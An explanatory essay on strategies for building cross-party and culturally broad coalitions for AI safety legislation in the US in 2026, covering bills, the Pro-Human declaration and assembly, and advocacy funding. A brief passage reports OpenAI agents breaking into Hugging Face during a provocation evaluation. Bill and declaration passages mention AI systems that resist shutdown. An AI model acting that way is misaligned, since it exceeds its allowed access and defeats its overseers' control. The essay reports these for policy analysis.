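# Cross-party and culturally broad coalitions for AI safety policy

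## What the dispute is about

On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group, had organised. Sanders is a socialist senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats. Bannon was a White House strategist in Donald Trump's first term and remains his ally. Both wanted the federal government to restrain the companies that build advanced AI, but their remedies had little in common. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home, as Curi reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026). NPR's reporters saw "little sign of agreement" between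 the two on how to regulate the technology, in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), published by the Ohio radio station WYSO.

People who want laws on the most capable AI systems have to decide whom to recruit. They could seek allies in both parties, bring in as many parts of society as possible, or work mainly through the party that seems more ready to act. It is also unclear whether a coalition can get a law passed if its members share a fear but don't agree on a remedy.

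The AI safety movement consists of researchers, advocates and donors who seek to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Its proposals apply mostly to frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the evidence about the movement's choice of allies comes from the United States, and much of the argument depends on features of American lawmaking that other countries do not share.

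### What the movement asks of governments

The movement has no single programme, but some demands recur. One is that someone other than the developer should test a model. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers to submit their models to the government for testing. An article in the Hindustan Times in September 2026 ranked it the toughest of the federal bills then under consideration.

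Another demand is for incident reports, so that officials learn of failures directly from the company. A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 gives AI firms 15 days to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million. Which incidents such a law covers depends heavily on its wording. According to the Hindustan Times, the California law did not cover the episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the break-in happened during an evaluation designed to provoke bad behaviour.

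Audits go further than reports because an outside examiner checks the developer's safety practices whether or not anything has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act, which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in June 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. It would also give the Secretary of Commerce the power to halt a dangerous model. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Hindustan Times, describing what appears to be the same bill, gives its threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate proposal from the California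 Democrat Ted Lieu, would require companies to keep a technical means of shutting their systems down.

The most far-reaching demand is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would bar the release of such systems and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill defines superintelligence by capabilities such as accelerating AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down. Sanders wants the ban to be permanent. The ban in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the statement of principles behind the September assembly, would lapse once there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could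 be built safely and "strong public buy-in". Someone who hopes for superintelligence eventually could therefore sign the declaration and oppose the Sanders bill.

A politician who favours "regulating AI" may mean only reporting rules, which leave companies free to build what they like, and not halt orders or bans, which restrict what they can build. The number of supporters is therefore not very informative unless it is clear which measures they support.

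### How an American bill becomes law

After a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, it normally goes to the committee that handles its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, so the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks which ones get attention. To advance a bill, committee members vote on amendments in a meeting called a "markup" and then decide by simple majority whether to report the bill to the full chamber. Many reported bills never get a floor vote.

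In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the two main routes they use. The House considers most bills under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires the support of two-thirds of the members voting. For a bill that the minority opposes, the leaders can have the Rules Committee, where their party outnumbers the other by nine to four, write special terms of debate. The terms and the bill then each need only a simple majority, so a united majority party can pass a bill without any minority votes.

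The Senate works differently because its rules give a simple majority no way to end debate on a bill. Senators who object can filibuster, which means keeping debate open or threatening to. To stop them, at least 16 senators sign a motion for "cloture", and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of the Senate agree, usually 60 senators, at most 30 more hours of consideration remain, and then a simple majority can pass the bill. Supporters often have to go through this just to bring a bill up. According to the U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture*, the threshold was two-thirds of those voting from 1917 until 1975, and in the 2010s senators lowered it to a simple majority for nominations but not for legislation. Bills on some subjects related to AI can get 60 votes. On 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and energy costs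 that would protect electricity customers from the expense of data centres, though it still had to consider amendments and vote on final passage.

Both chambers must then agree to identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and a vetoed bill becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber override him. Overrides are rare, so in practice Congress has to consider the president's wishes while writing the bill. Congress can get a measure past a hostile president by attaching it to legislation he can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill or government funding bills.

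Neither speaker at the September assembly wanted to rely on this procedure alone. Bannon said that Congress would take too long and that "This is going to have to be executive action" (Stan, *Hit the brakes*, 2026). An executive order needs no votes in Congress but does need a willing president. The day before the assembly, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Trump would also have to negotiate Sanders's treaty, and two-thirds of voting senators would then have to approve it, a higher threshold than cloture.

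Every governor can veto bills, though the vote needed to override a veto varies by state, and few state chambers have anything like the U.S. Senate's 60-vote hurdle. A party that holds the governorship and the whole legislature can therefore usually pass a law over the other party's objections. Congress can then preempt that law, meaning override it with a federal rule on the same subject. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A movement that wins in the states with one party's votes may thus still need the other party in Congress, if only to block a preemption bill.

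### Both parties, many cultures, one policy

Advocates who speak of a "broad coalition" can mean at least three things. They may mean that the coalition is cross-party, or bipartisan, with active supporters in both major parties. They may mean that its members come from many cultures and classes, including churches, unions, parents' groups and rural towns. Or they may mean that everyone in it supports the same policy. People confuse these meanings because a single event can seem to show all of them, but a coalition can have any one without the others.

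The Obernolte–Trahan draft was bipartisan in that it had a sponsor from each party. Producing it did not require a mass membership, and it did not satisfy the safety movement, since one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Sponsorship from both parties made the draft easier to pass but did not settle whether it was good policy.

Cultural breadth is easiest to see in the signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. They include more than 900 individuals and 313 organisations, among them Bannon, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Even there, agreement on policy is limited. The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, supported the "spirit" of the principles but attached its own statement, in which it asked for stronger collective bargaining, copyright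 protection and a voice for workers in AI research. It also refused to concede that the adoption of AI is inevitable. A coalition can also be culturally broad without spanning the parties. An alliance of union locals, Black churches and screenwriters would be culturally very mixed but might contain hardly any Republicans.

Democrats disagree with one another about AI policy. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between those who prefer to compromise and those who want sweeping regulation. After the election, the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* listed their remaining differences, which include licensing, liability and taxation. Their proposals range from technical standards issued by a federal agency to a bank-style charter for AI firms. The day before Sanders spoke at the assembly, Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed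 an initiative to rebuild the party's ties with the technology industry. The closest agreement on policy is among Sanders, Casar and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, who all support one bill to ban superintelligence. All three belong to the left of American politics.

Concessions that win votes can also hurt parts of the movement. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation with Anthropic's backing, told the Hindustan Times that supporters of federal rules may have to compromise to win over both parties. They may have to give ground on how easily the government can shut down an errant model, and on whether a bill should cover only existential risks or also legal liability and children's use of chatbots. If winning Republican votes meant dropping the provisions on children, the parents who came to the Washington ballroom would have less reason to stay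 in the alliance. If it meant weakening the shutdown power, the people who worry most about catastrophe would lose out.

### The three positions, and why the question became urgent

Some advocates favour a single-issue group, an organisation that takes positions on only one subject, because they want to win support for AI safety in both parties and antagonise neither. Others favour a wide alliance in which left, right, labour and religious groups press together for limits on AI, each for its own reasons. A third camp favours a one-party strategy, which means writing AI safety into one party's programme, in practice the Democrats', and helping that party win.

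Before November 2026 there was little room for this argument. Republicans held both chambers of Congress, so no federal law could move without their consent at every stage, and House Speaker Mike Johnson held that AI companies should police themselves. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections, in which 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor". From January 2027 they will chair every committee and control the House floor, but they will still lack the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Trump keeps the veto until January 2029. Under this divided government, Democrats can pass a strong AI bill through the House on their own, but they need Republican support to make it law.

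Some House members were soon seeking a stronger bill, while others put their effort into a standing group with the other party. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. In the same month, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with two Democrats and a Republican as co-chairs.

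AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) reported no clear consensus on preemption or on which core ideas could reach a final bill, but it found some Republicans willing to help slow the technology down. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that favours mandatory audits, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress. The National Law Review, however, expected many proposals to stall until the 2028 election cycle and thought children's online safety and chip export controls had the best odds.

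That delay need not defeat the one-party strategy. Carson predicts that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 will favour "a pause of some kind", and a Democratic president could sign what Trump would veto. But the next president does not take office until January 2029. Until then, a federal AI law needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, and the frontier developers will keep building AI systems.

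## The case for a single issue with friends in both parties

Those who favour a single-issue group point out that neither American party stays in power for long. The presidency changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025, and either party could win it in 2028. A cause tied to one party advances mainly while that party governs. In other years, unfriendly committee chairs ignore its bills, and an unfriendly president can revoke earlier executive orders that supported it.

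Opposition from one party can be worse for an issue than neglect by both. Political scientists use the term "issue ownership" for voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Once a party owns an issue, its rivals may take the opposite side just because that party took it up first. After Trump repealed Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, some people in the safety movement concluded that Biden's sponsorship had turned Republicans against a subject on which they had been fairly neutral. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, saw both a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. He said the Republican staffers he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks but were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position. This is one advocate's impression, but it matches what the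 theory of issue ownership predicts.

How much a party fight would hurt the movement depends on which policies it needs. Gun control is bitterly partisan, yet many voters in both parties want to keep guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. A partisan fight over AI might likewise leave support for incident reporting intact but block any power to halt a model. People who think reporting rules are enough therefore have little to fear from such a fight, but those who want a treaty with China need more senators than either party normally has.

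The argument also depends on how soon dangerous AI systems might arrive. If they are decades away, a movement can wait for its party to return to power, but if they are a few years away, it has to deal with whoever governs now. Advocates who accept all this conclude that they should speak publicly about AI and nothing else, and look for champions in both parties.

### The "second cause" essay

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* states this rule most sharply, using the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people begin to wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has time for other causes. They stop seeing it as an emergency and start treating it as another political cause.

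The author accepts that the movement must engage in politics, since it asks governments to license developers and sign treaties. The essay calls this kind of politics "load-bearing" because the mission depends on it. Everything else is "hobby politics", such as a safety researcher's opinions on the Middle East, immigration or housing in San Francisco. The person who posts such an opinion enjoys the argument, but the whole movement loses some credibility with people who don't already agree with it.

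The author argues that appealing to universal values won't be enough to keep AI safety from becoming a party issue, because it did not work for climate change. Industries that stand to lose from regulation will try to attach AI safety to one side, and the movement's requests make that easy, since regulating technology companies sounds left-wing and competing with China sounds right-wing. The author proposes that safety organisations endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety, and take no institutional position on other subjects. People with more public safety roles should keep their other causes more private. The movement should also cultivate champions on the left and the right.

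The essay relies on analogy and does not measure how much harm off-topic comment does. One reader offered Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, as a counterexample, because he posts about many subjects and has still left no doubt that he takes climate change seriously. The author replied that Stallman had repeatedly damaged his own cause by alienating people, for no benefit. One man's career is too little evidence to settle the matter. But an individual researcher needs little more than some self-restraint to follow the rule, so even a small effect would justify it. An organisation whose partners expect support in return gives up more by following it.

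### Shared framing and shared facts

Self-restraint removes one source of trouble, but advocates could also take active steps. An effective altruist, a member of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, proposed several after looking at issues that had largely avoided party conflict, such as aviation safety and protecting the ozone layer. Under this proposal, advocates would describe AI risk in plain language and appeal to values both parties hold, such as concern for future generations. They would treat it as a technical problem where possible and avoid familiar disputes such as socialism versus capitalism. They would also stay neutral toward the field of AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased models and which many people associate with the left.

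Experts from both parties would issue joint statements so that the subject did not become identified with either one. Researchers would give journalists of different political leanings the same early access to their findings. Standardised safety tests would give both parties measurements they could use. Developers would report failures to a confidential database modelled on the one for aviation incidents. Politicians from both parties would get annual briefings.

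The author claimed no expertise in politicisation and called the suggestions tentative. The ozone comparison is probably too hopeful. Scientists could point to a hole in the ozone layer, and industry helped devise the remedy. A test can show that an AI model can break into a computer system, but people who accept that result can still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Parts of the AI industry are also paying to defeat candidates who favour regulation.

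In May 2026, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden's, published a cross-party op-ed in the New York Times, *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* (2026). It also appears on the website of Ball's employer, the Foundation for American Innovation. They began by noting that they belong to different parties and worked for "very different presidents". They warned of immediate risks to national security and said that Washington lacked urgency. One of their examples was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software.

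They asked Congress to require audits of developers' safety claims by "independent expert bodies overseen by the government". They also wanted tighter export controls on advanced chips, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), which quotes them as saying they "disagree on plenty". National security suits a cross-party appeal because a Republican can support measures on those grounds without endorsing business regulation in general. The op-ed shows that two specialists with different loyalties can agree on a short list of measures. Neither man held office when it appeared, though, so it is weak evidence of how many Republicans in Congress would vote to require audits.

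### Who talks to lawmakers

Joint statements have little effect if nobody takes them to Congress. In 2025 Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on American AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He thought this ratio was backwards, because a policy paper changes nothing until someone persuades an official to act on it. The value of another researcher therefore depends on how many advocates can use the work.

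The count is approximate. Green-Lowe sorted people by their websites and LinkedIn biographies, left out technical safety researchers and did not publish the list. He also had an interest in the answer, because most of the movement's institutional donors had declined to fund his group and he expected its ten staff to lose their jobs. But he did check whether counting researchers' own advocacy would change the result. Assuming that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective as a professional advocate, he still got a ratio close to three to one.

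Donors often worry that clumsy advocacy will do harm. Green-Lowe replied that anyone who can hold a polite conversation will avoid offending politicians, and that delay would not prevent opposition. By his count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists, some of whom would notice a safety bill whenever it appeared. He took the danger of partisan association more seriously but thought about four hours of training per person could deal with it. Staff can learn, for instance, to stop comparing AI to global warming or Covid at work. He also advised groups to hire from both parties, check open letters for insults to either one, and endorse only bills with sponsors from both.

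One of his readers objected that this training would not have saved Biden's executive order. Its supporters had made technocratic arguments to the people then in power, and Republicans turned against the result anyway. Green-Lowe answered that this was why he insisted on sponsors from both parties, which an executive order cannot have. He added that when legislators refuse, advocates must respect the refusal, however worried they are. This is a serious drawback for a view that rests partly on urgency, because the rule gives a party that keeps refusing a veto over the movement's whole programme.

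*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, repeats Green-Lowe's ratio and agrees that the movement underinvests in advocacy. Its author responds differently to the worry about backfiring, arguing that advocacy can do less damage because AI policy is already partisan. The author estimates that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), but that only about three were pushing for safety even at some disadvantage to themselves. With so few committed champions, both parties still have plenty of members to recruit, whether or not AI policy is already partisan.

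### How Public First puts the view into practice

Public First applies the single-issue view to elections. Two former members of the House, Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded it in response to Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict AI regulation. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, partly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman.

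Three super PACs are attached to Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats. Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Public First PAC works with both parties. Because the committees are separate, a Republican candidate can accept help from one that spends nothing on Democrats, which matters in a primary where rivals look for signs of disloyalty.

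The network's first advertisements backed two Republicans, The Spokesman-Review reported. The ads for Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, focused on her work on children's online safety. The ads for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska praised his support for keeping AI chips from China. Conservative voters would thus recognise each candidate's reason to support AI safeguards.

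Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026 and was its only disclosed donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By the end of June, the group said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The super PACs do have to disclose their donors. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

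Separate committees do not guarantee equal spending. In that quarter Jobs and Democracy PAC received $3.3 million from Public First PAC and nearly $10 million from the nonprofit, and the network spent heavily on Alex Bores, who lost a Democratic primary in New York. Defending Our Values ended the quarter with nearly $315,000, down from about $1.3 million three months earlier. One quarter proves little, since primaries fall on different dates, but Republicans who suspect the network is a Democratic project could cite these filings as evidence.

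### When silence looks like evasion

Potential partners may find a single-issue group hard to trust. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, for instance, also wants stronger collective bargaining. If a union asks a single-issue group for its view on that, the group has to say it has none. The union may take this as a polite refusal, or as a sign that the group wants its members' support but isn't interested in their problems. A left-wing reader of the "second cause" essay similarly complained that going "bipartisan" meant courting a pro-industry right and neglecting harms that are already happening.

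The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, and so rejects the movement's basic premise that the technology will transform the world. The author also named Republicans who worry about AI, including Hawley, Blackburn and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. This explains why the movement should not join the left, but it doesn't answer the union. On collective bargaining in general, a single-issue group could reasonably tell the union that it applies the same rule to everybody, including gun-rights groups and churches.

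The essay's distinction works less well for job losses caused by AI, or for chatbots that harm children. These are plainly AI issues, but they are not about human extinction, so the distinction does not settle whether a safety group should discuss them. Public First does, which gives it more to offer each party, though a politician who wins on children's safety has not promised anything about testing frontier models.

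Advocates can also become cautious about naming the risks of AI itself. The head of CeSIA describes how about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials would dismiss the letter if it named a risk the officials disagreed with, so the final text named none. CeSIA declined to sign. The single-issue argument does not require this silence, because the reason to drop other subjects is to get people to listen to advocates about AI.

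### Money from a frontier developer

The second objection is that a group partly funded by Anthropic cannot claim independence from the industry it wants to regulate. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile of the network, reports that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit it. After winning the New York primary, Micah Lasher treated both sides' money as corporate money. Fortune (2026) reports that the rival AI factions had spent $27 million on the race, $19 million of it from the pro-safety side, and that Lasher told the companies "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher did not oppose regulation and was promising to protect children, jobs and the environment, so the money had somewhat distanced the network from a likely ally.

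Ball and Buchanan met the same suspicion, and their op-ed disclosed that Buchanan advises Anthropic. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile commentary, argues that compulsory audits impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but a start-up of seven engineers cannot. It adds that almost everyone qualified to conduct the audits works for the big developers or for institutions they fund. On this reading, Ball and Buchanan agree, despite having advised opposing administrations, because they answer to the same interests.

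Careful drafting can address the complaint about costs. Green-Lowe points out that a company that can spend a billion dollars on computing power can afford a million for an audit, so a law limited to the largest models would not apply to the seven engineers. The shortage of independent auditors is harder to fix, and a law would have to bar auditors from taking money from the companies they examine.

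Public First's defenders can argue that candidates facing Leading the Future need help. Carson says that because of the network's money "no elected official will stand alone" for backing safeguards. He also says that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X have given, which suggests support beyond one company. According to a spokesman, Anthropic's $20 million can be spent only on educating the public about AI policy, not for political purposes. But money that covers education frees other donations for campaigns, which weakens that restriction. The disclosed gift is only a quarter of the $80 million, and outsiders cannot tell who gave most of the rest. Public First Action could publish the names, which would let a sceptical Republican or union official check how far the group depends on Anthropic.

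## The case for a wide alliance of left, right, labour and religious groups

Supporters of a wide alliance think the AI safety movement cannot win alone, however careful its message, because too few voters share its main worry. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) last among its possible concerns about AI. Job losses and the effect on human relationships ranked higher (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Many people who rarely think about extinction already want to restrain AI companies because of their jobs, children, faith or power bills. Supporters of an alliance expect these people to back many of the same laws as the safety movement, and would rather campaign with them now than first persuade them to fear extinction.

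### One opponent, many grievances

An early version of the argument dates from 2023, when researchers in AI ethics and AI safety were often hostile to each other. A researcher in solar geoengineering, the study of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, urged them to stop quarrelling. The researcher argued that their problems had a common source, which was that a few companies could make decisions affecting everyone with almost no oversight. If AI stayed stupid, those companies would go on releasing biased and unreliable products, and if it became superintelligent, they might lose control of it. In either case, it would help to slow or halt their research, reduce the hype and expose the companies to more public scrutiny. The two camps could therefore act together without settling which harm mattered most.

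The author pointed to coalitions that had held back solar geoengineering, genetically modified crops and, in some regions, nuclear power. All of these coalitions were trying to stop a technology, which takes less agreement than writing rules for it. Two groups can oppose a power station without agreeing on where the electricity should come from, but a law on AI audits has to specify which companies it covers, who audits them and what happens to those that fail. The precedents are therefore more encouraging for a pause, or for blocking a preemption bill, than for an audit law. The two camps' problems also overlap less than the author supposed. A person who fears superintelligence would fear it even if a well-supervised government laboratory built it, and biased hiring software may come from a small firm that a law on frontier developers would not cover.

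Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) restates this case, using "normies" to mean ordinary people outside the field. Transformer is a news publication about AI whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, the group that has done the most to build such an alliance. The article quotes Alex McCoy, who headed the left coalition at the advocacy group Humans First. He argues that persuasion will never match the industry's money and political influence, so the movement needs allies with power of their own. In his view, extinction does not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but jobs, surveillance, children and data centres can. He calls these four issues the "symptoms" of a small group of billionaires gathering unchecked power.

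John Sherman, a former television producer who leads the AI Risk Network, gives the example of a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI policies at his office, and a data centre is going up behind the neighbourhood school. His teenager spends hours with ChatGPT, and his older child wants to leave college for a construction job. Each of them has a reason other than extinction to join a campaign against the AI companies. Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he thinks advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination".

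This is a theory of how to gain power, and its supporters have little direct evidence for it. Transformer concedes there are no hard numbers showing that a more diverse movement would find it easier to pass AI laws. The article also relies mostly on left-wing organisers. One reader replied that a left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing administration, citing the role Trump's supporters played in resisting a Republican senator's plan to sell public land. The same reader thought mass unemployment and extinction could alarm the populist right if advocates described them in its own terms.

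A mass movement is also harder to keep in order. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. Transformer suggests that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not produced the violence one might have expected. That is plausible, though one attack is too little evidence to confirm or refute it. But Sherman lost a job at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, about two weeks into it, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the language.

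### How the Future of Life Institute built its declaration

The Future of Life Institute began with a narrow demand in October 2025, when it published a one-sentence call for a ban on superintelligence. The call set the same two conditions for lifting the ban that the declaration later adopted. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Bannon and Rice among the signatories, along with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, five Nobel laureates and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was among Trump's earliest supporters. Polling released with the statement found that 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while another 34% would allow it only once developers had shown it was safe and controllable.

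The institute then tried to get a similar mix of people to agree on much more. About 90 of them met in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026, and none knew who else was coming until they arrived, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The group included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and former organisers for Sanders. The programme, which the Future of Life Institute posted with a draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, also lists staff from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Heritage Foundation and PauseAI US, and the official in charge of AI governance at the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, opened the meeting by claiming that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated, according to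 the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*.

Participants wrote the declaration over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the institute's 4 March press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The release gives the number of principles as 33, which matches the published *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. An AFP report, published by TAG24 as *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, gives it as 34. The draft lists one principle, on companies' honesty about what their systems can do, under two headings, which may explain the difference.

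The principles fall under five headings, and most partners can find some that address their own concerns. Safety researchers get the conditional ban on superintelligence, a compulsory off-switch, and a rule against systems that improve themselves or resist shutdown. Critics of corporate power get opposition to monopolies and government bailouts. Religious conservatives get one principle that AI should not replace family, friendship and faith communities, and another that it must not restrict religious practice. Parents get a ban on products that exploit children's emotional attachment, and a requirement that companies test whether a chatbot makes suicidal thoughts worse before releasing it. Other principles would deny AI systems legal personhood and impose criminal penalties on executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

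Signing the declaration commits nobody to very much. Signatories to the printed version agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, and the institute wrote the preamble in its own name. This helps to explain how Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, could sign alongside people who want to stop his industry's most ambitious work. Some supporters still recorded reservations. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, wrote that the provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration before they became policy. Neither Heritage nor the ACLU is listed as a signatory organisation, although both had staff on the New Orleans programme.

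The Future of Life Institute also sought to show that the public agreed. For *New Poll* (2026), it asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two approaches to AI. Eighty per cent preferred the one that kept humans in charge, and 10% preferred fast development with light rules. Most Harris voters (89%) and Trump voters (73%) chose the first option. But that option also promised privacy, protection for children and accountable companies, so it is unclear which of these promises people liked. A question on superintelligence alone is more useful. On that question, 69% agreed with the declaration's conditional ban and 9% disagreed. This is close to the October poll, in which 64% wanted superhuman AI never or only after proof of safety.

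These results are compatible with Seismic's finding that existential risk ranks last, because voters may favour a ban when a pollster describes one and still give it no weight when they choose a candidate. An alliance would address this by attaching a popular but low-priority demand to issues that people vote on.

To reach voters directly, the institute launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human in February 2026, with a budget of up to $8 million. The advertisements ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. According to TAG24, the institute said it chose those states because AI was already affecting their economies. All five were also due to elect a senator that November.

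### The Pro-Human Assembly

Six months after the declaration, the institute brought some of its supporters together in public at the Pro-Human Assembly. The event was well timed, because less than a week earlier Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and gone on television to warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he was due to join Sanders and Bannon at the event.

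The line-up was wider than the two headline speakers. Scripps News reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal spoke, along with two Republican members of Congress, Senator Marsha Blackburn and Representative Chip Roy of Texas. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, also spoke. NPR reports that the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt attended, as did parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

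Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". He compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons and asked for binding international rules to replace the industry's voluntary standards. Bannon said his side were "not doomers" but would not let the companies do as they liked. Both men attacked the technology industry's "oligarchs". Bannon also accused companies that asked for safety rules of exploiting the crisis to build "a moat, a cartel". This matters for advocates who want his help, because he may suspect any audit law that Anthropic supports.

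Sanders and Bannon were further apart than their shared tone might suggest. Bannon wanted executive action rather than legislation, although the Hindustan Times reported that both men had called for urgent legislation. The next president could revoke Bannon's order in a day, but would be bound by Sanders's statute until Congress repealed it. Bannon also wants every Chinese national out of American AI laboratories, which would be unlikely to help a president negotiate the treaty Sanders wants.

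Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, Stan reports. On the day of the assembly, Vice-President J.D. Vance said that AI firms "building Frankenstein" should stop of their own accord, according to the Hindustan Times. It is hard to credit the assembly with either statement, because Coxon's resignation and the companies' own calls for a slowdown were getting heavy news coverage that week. But a Republican senator did share a platform with Sanders in September, which at least showed that she was willing to let her voters see them together.

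### What the partners ask for in their own words

The table compares the declaration with what some of the partners have asked for separately, in speeches, letters and statements. A dash means that the statements used here contain no specific demand on the subject, though the partner may have made one elsewhere. Sanders, for example, has called elsewhere for a halt to new data centres.

| Partner | Superintelligence ban | Audits or testing | Child protection | Liability | Data-centre limits |
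|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The declaration | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | Independent review of highly autonomous systems; chatbot tests before release | No emotional exploitation of children | Civil liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives | — |
| Bernie Sanders | Permanent, by statute | — | — | — | — |
| Steve Bannon | Signed the October 2025 call | Government approval before release | — | — | — |
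| Johnnie Moore | Signed the October 2025 call | — | — | — | — |
| AFL-CIO Tech Institute | — | Transparency and accountability in AI applications | — | — | — |
| Humans First | — | Government approval before release | Parental permission for companion-chatbot accounts | — | — |
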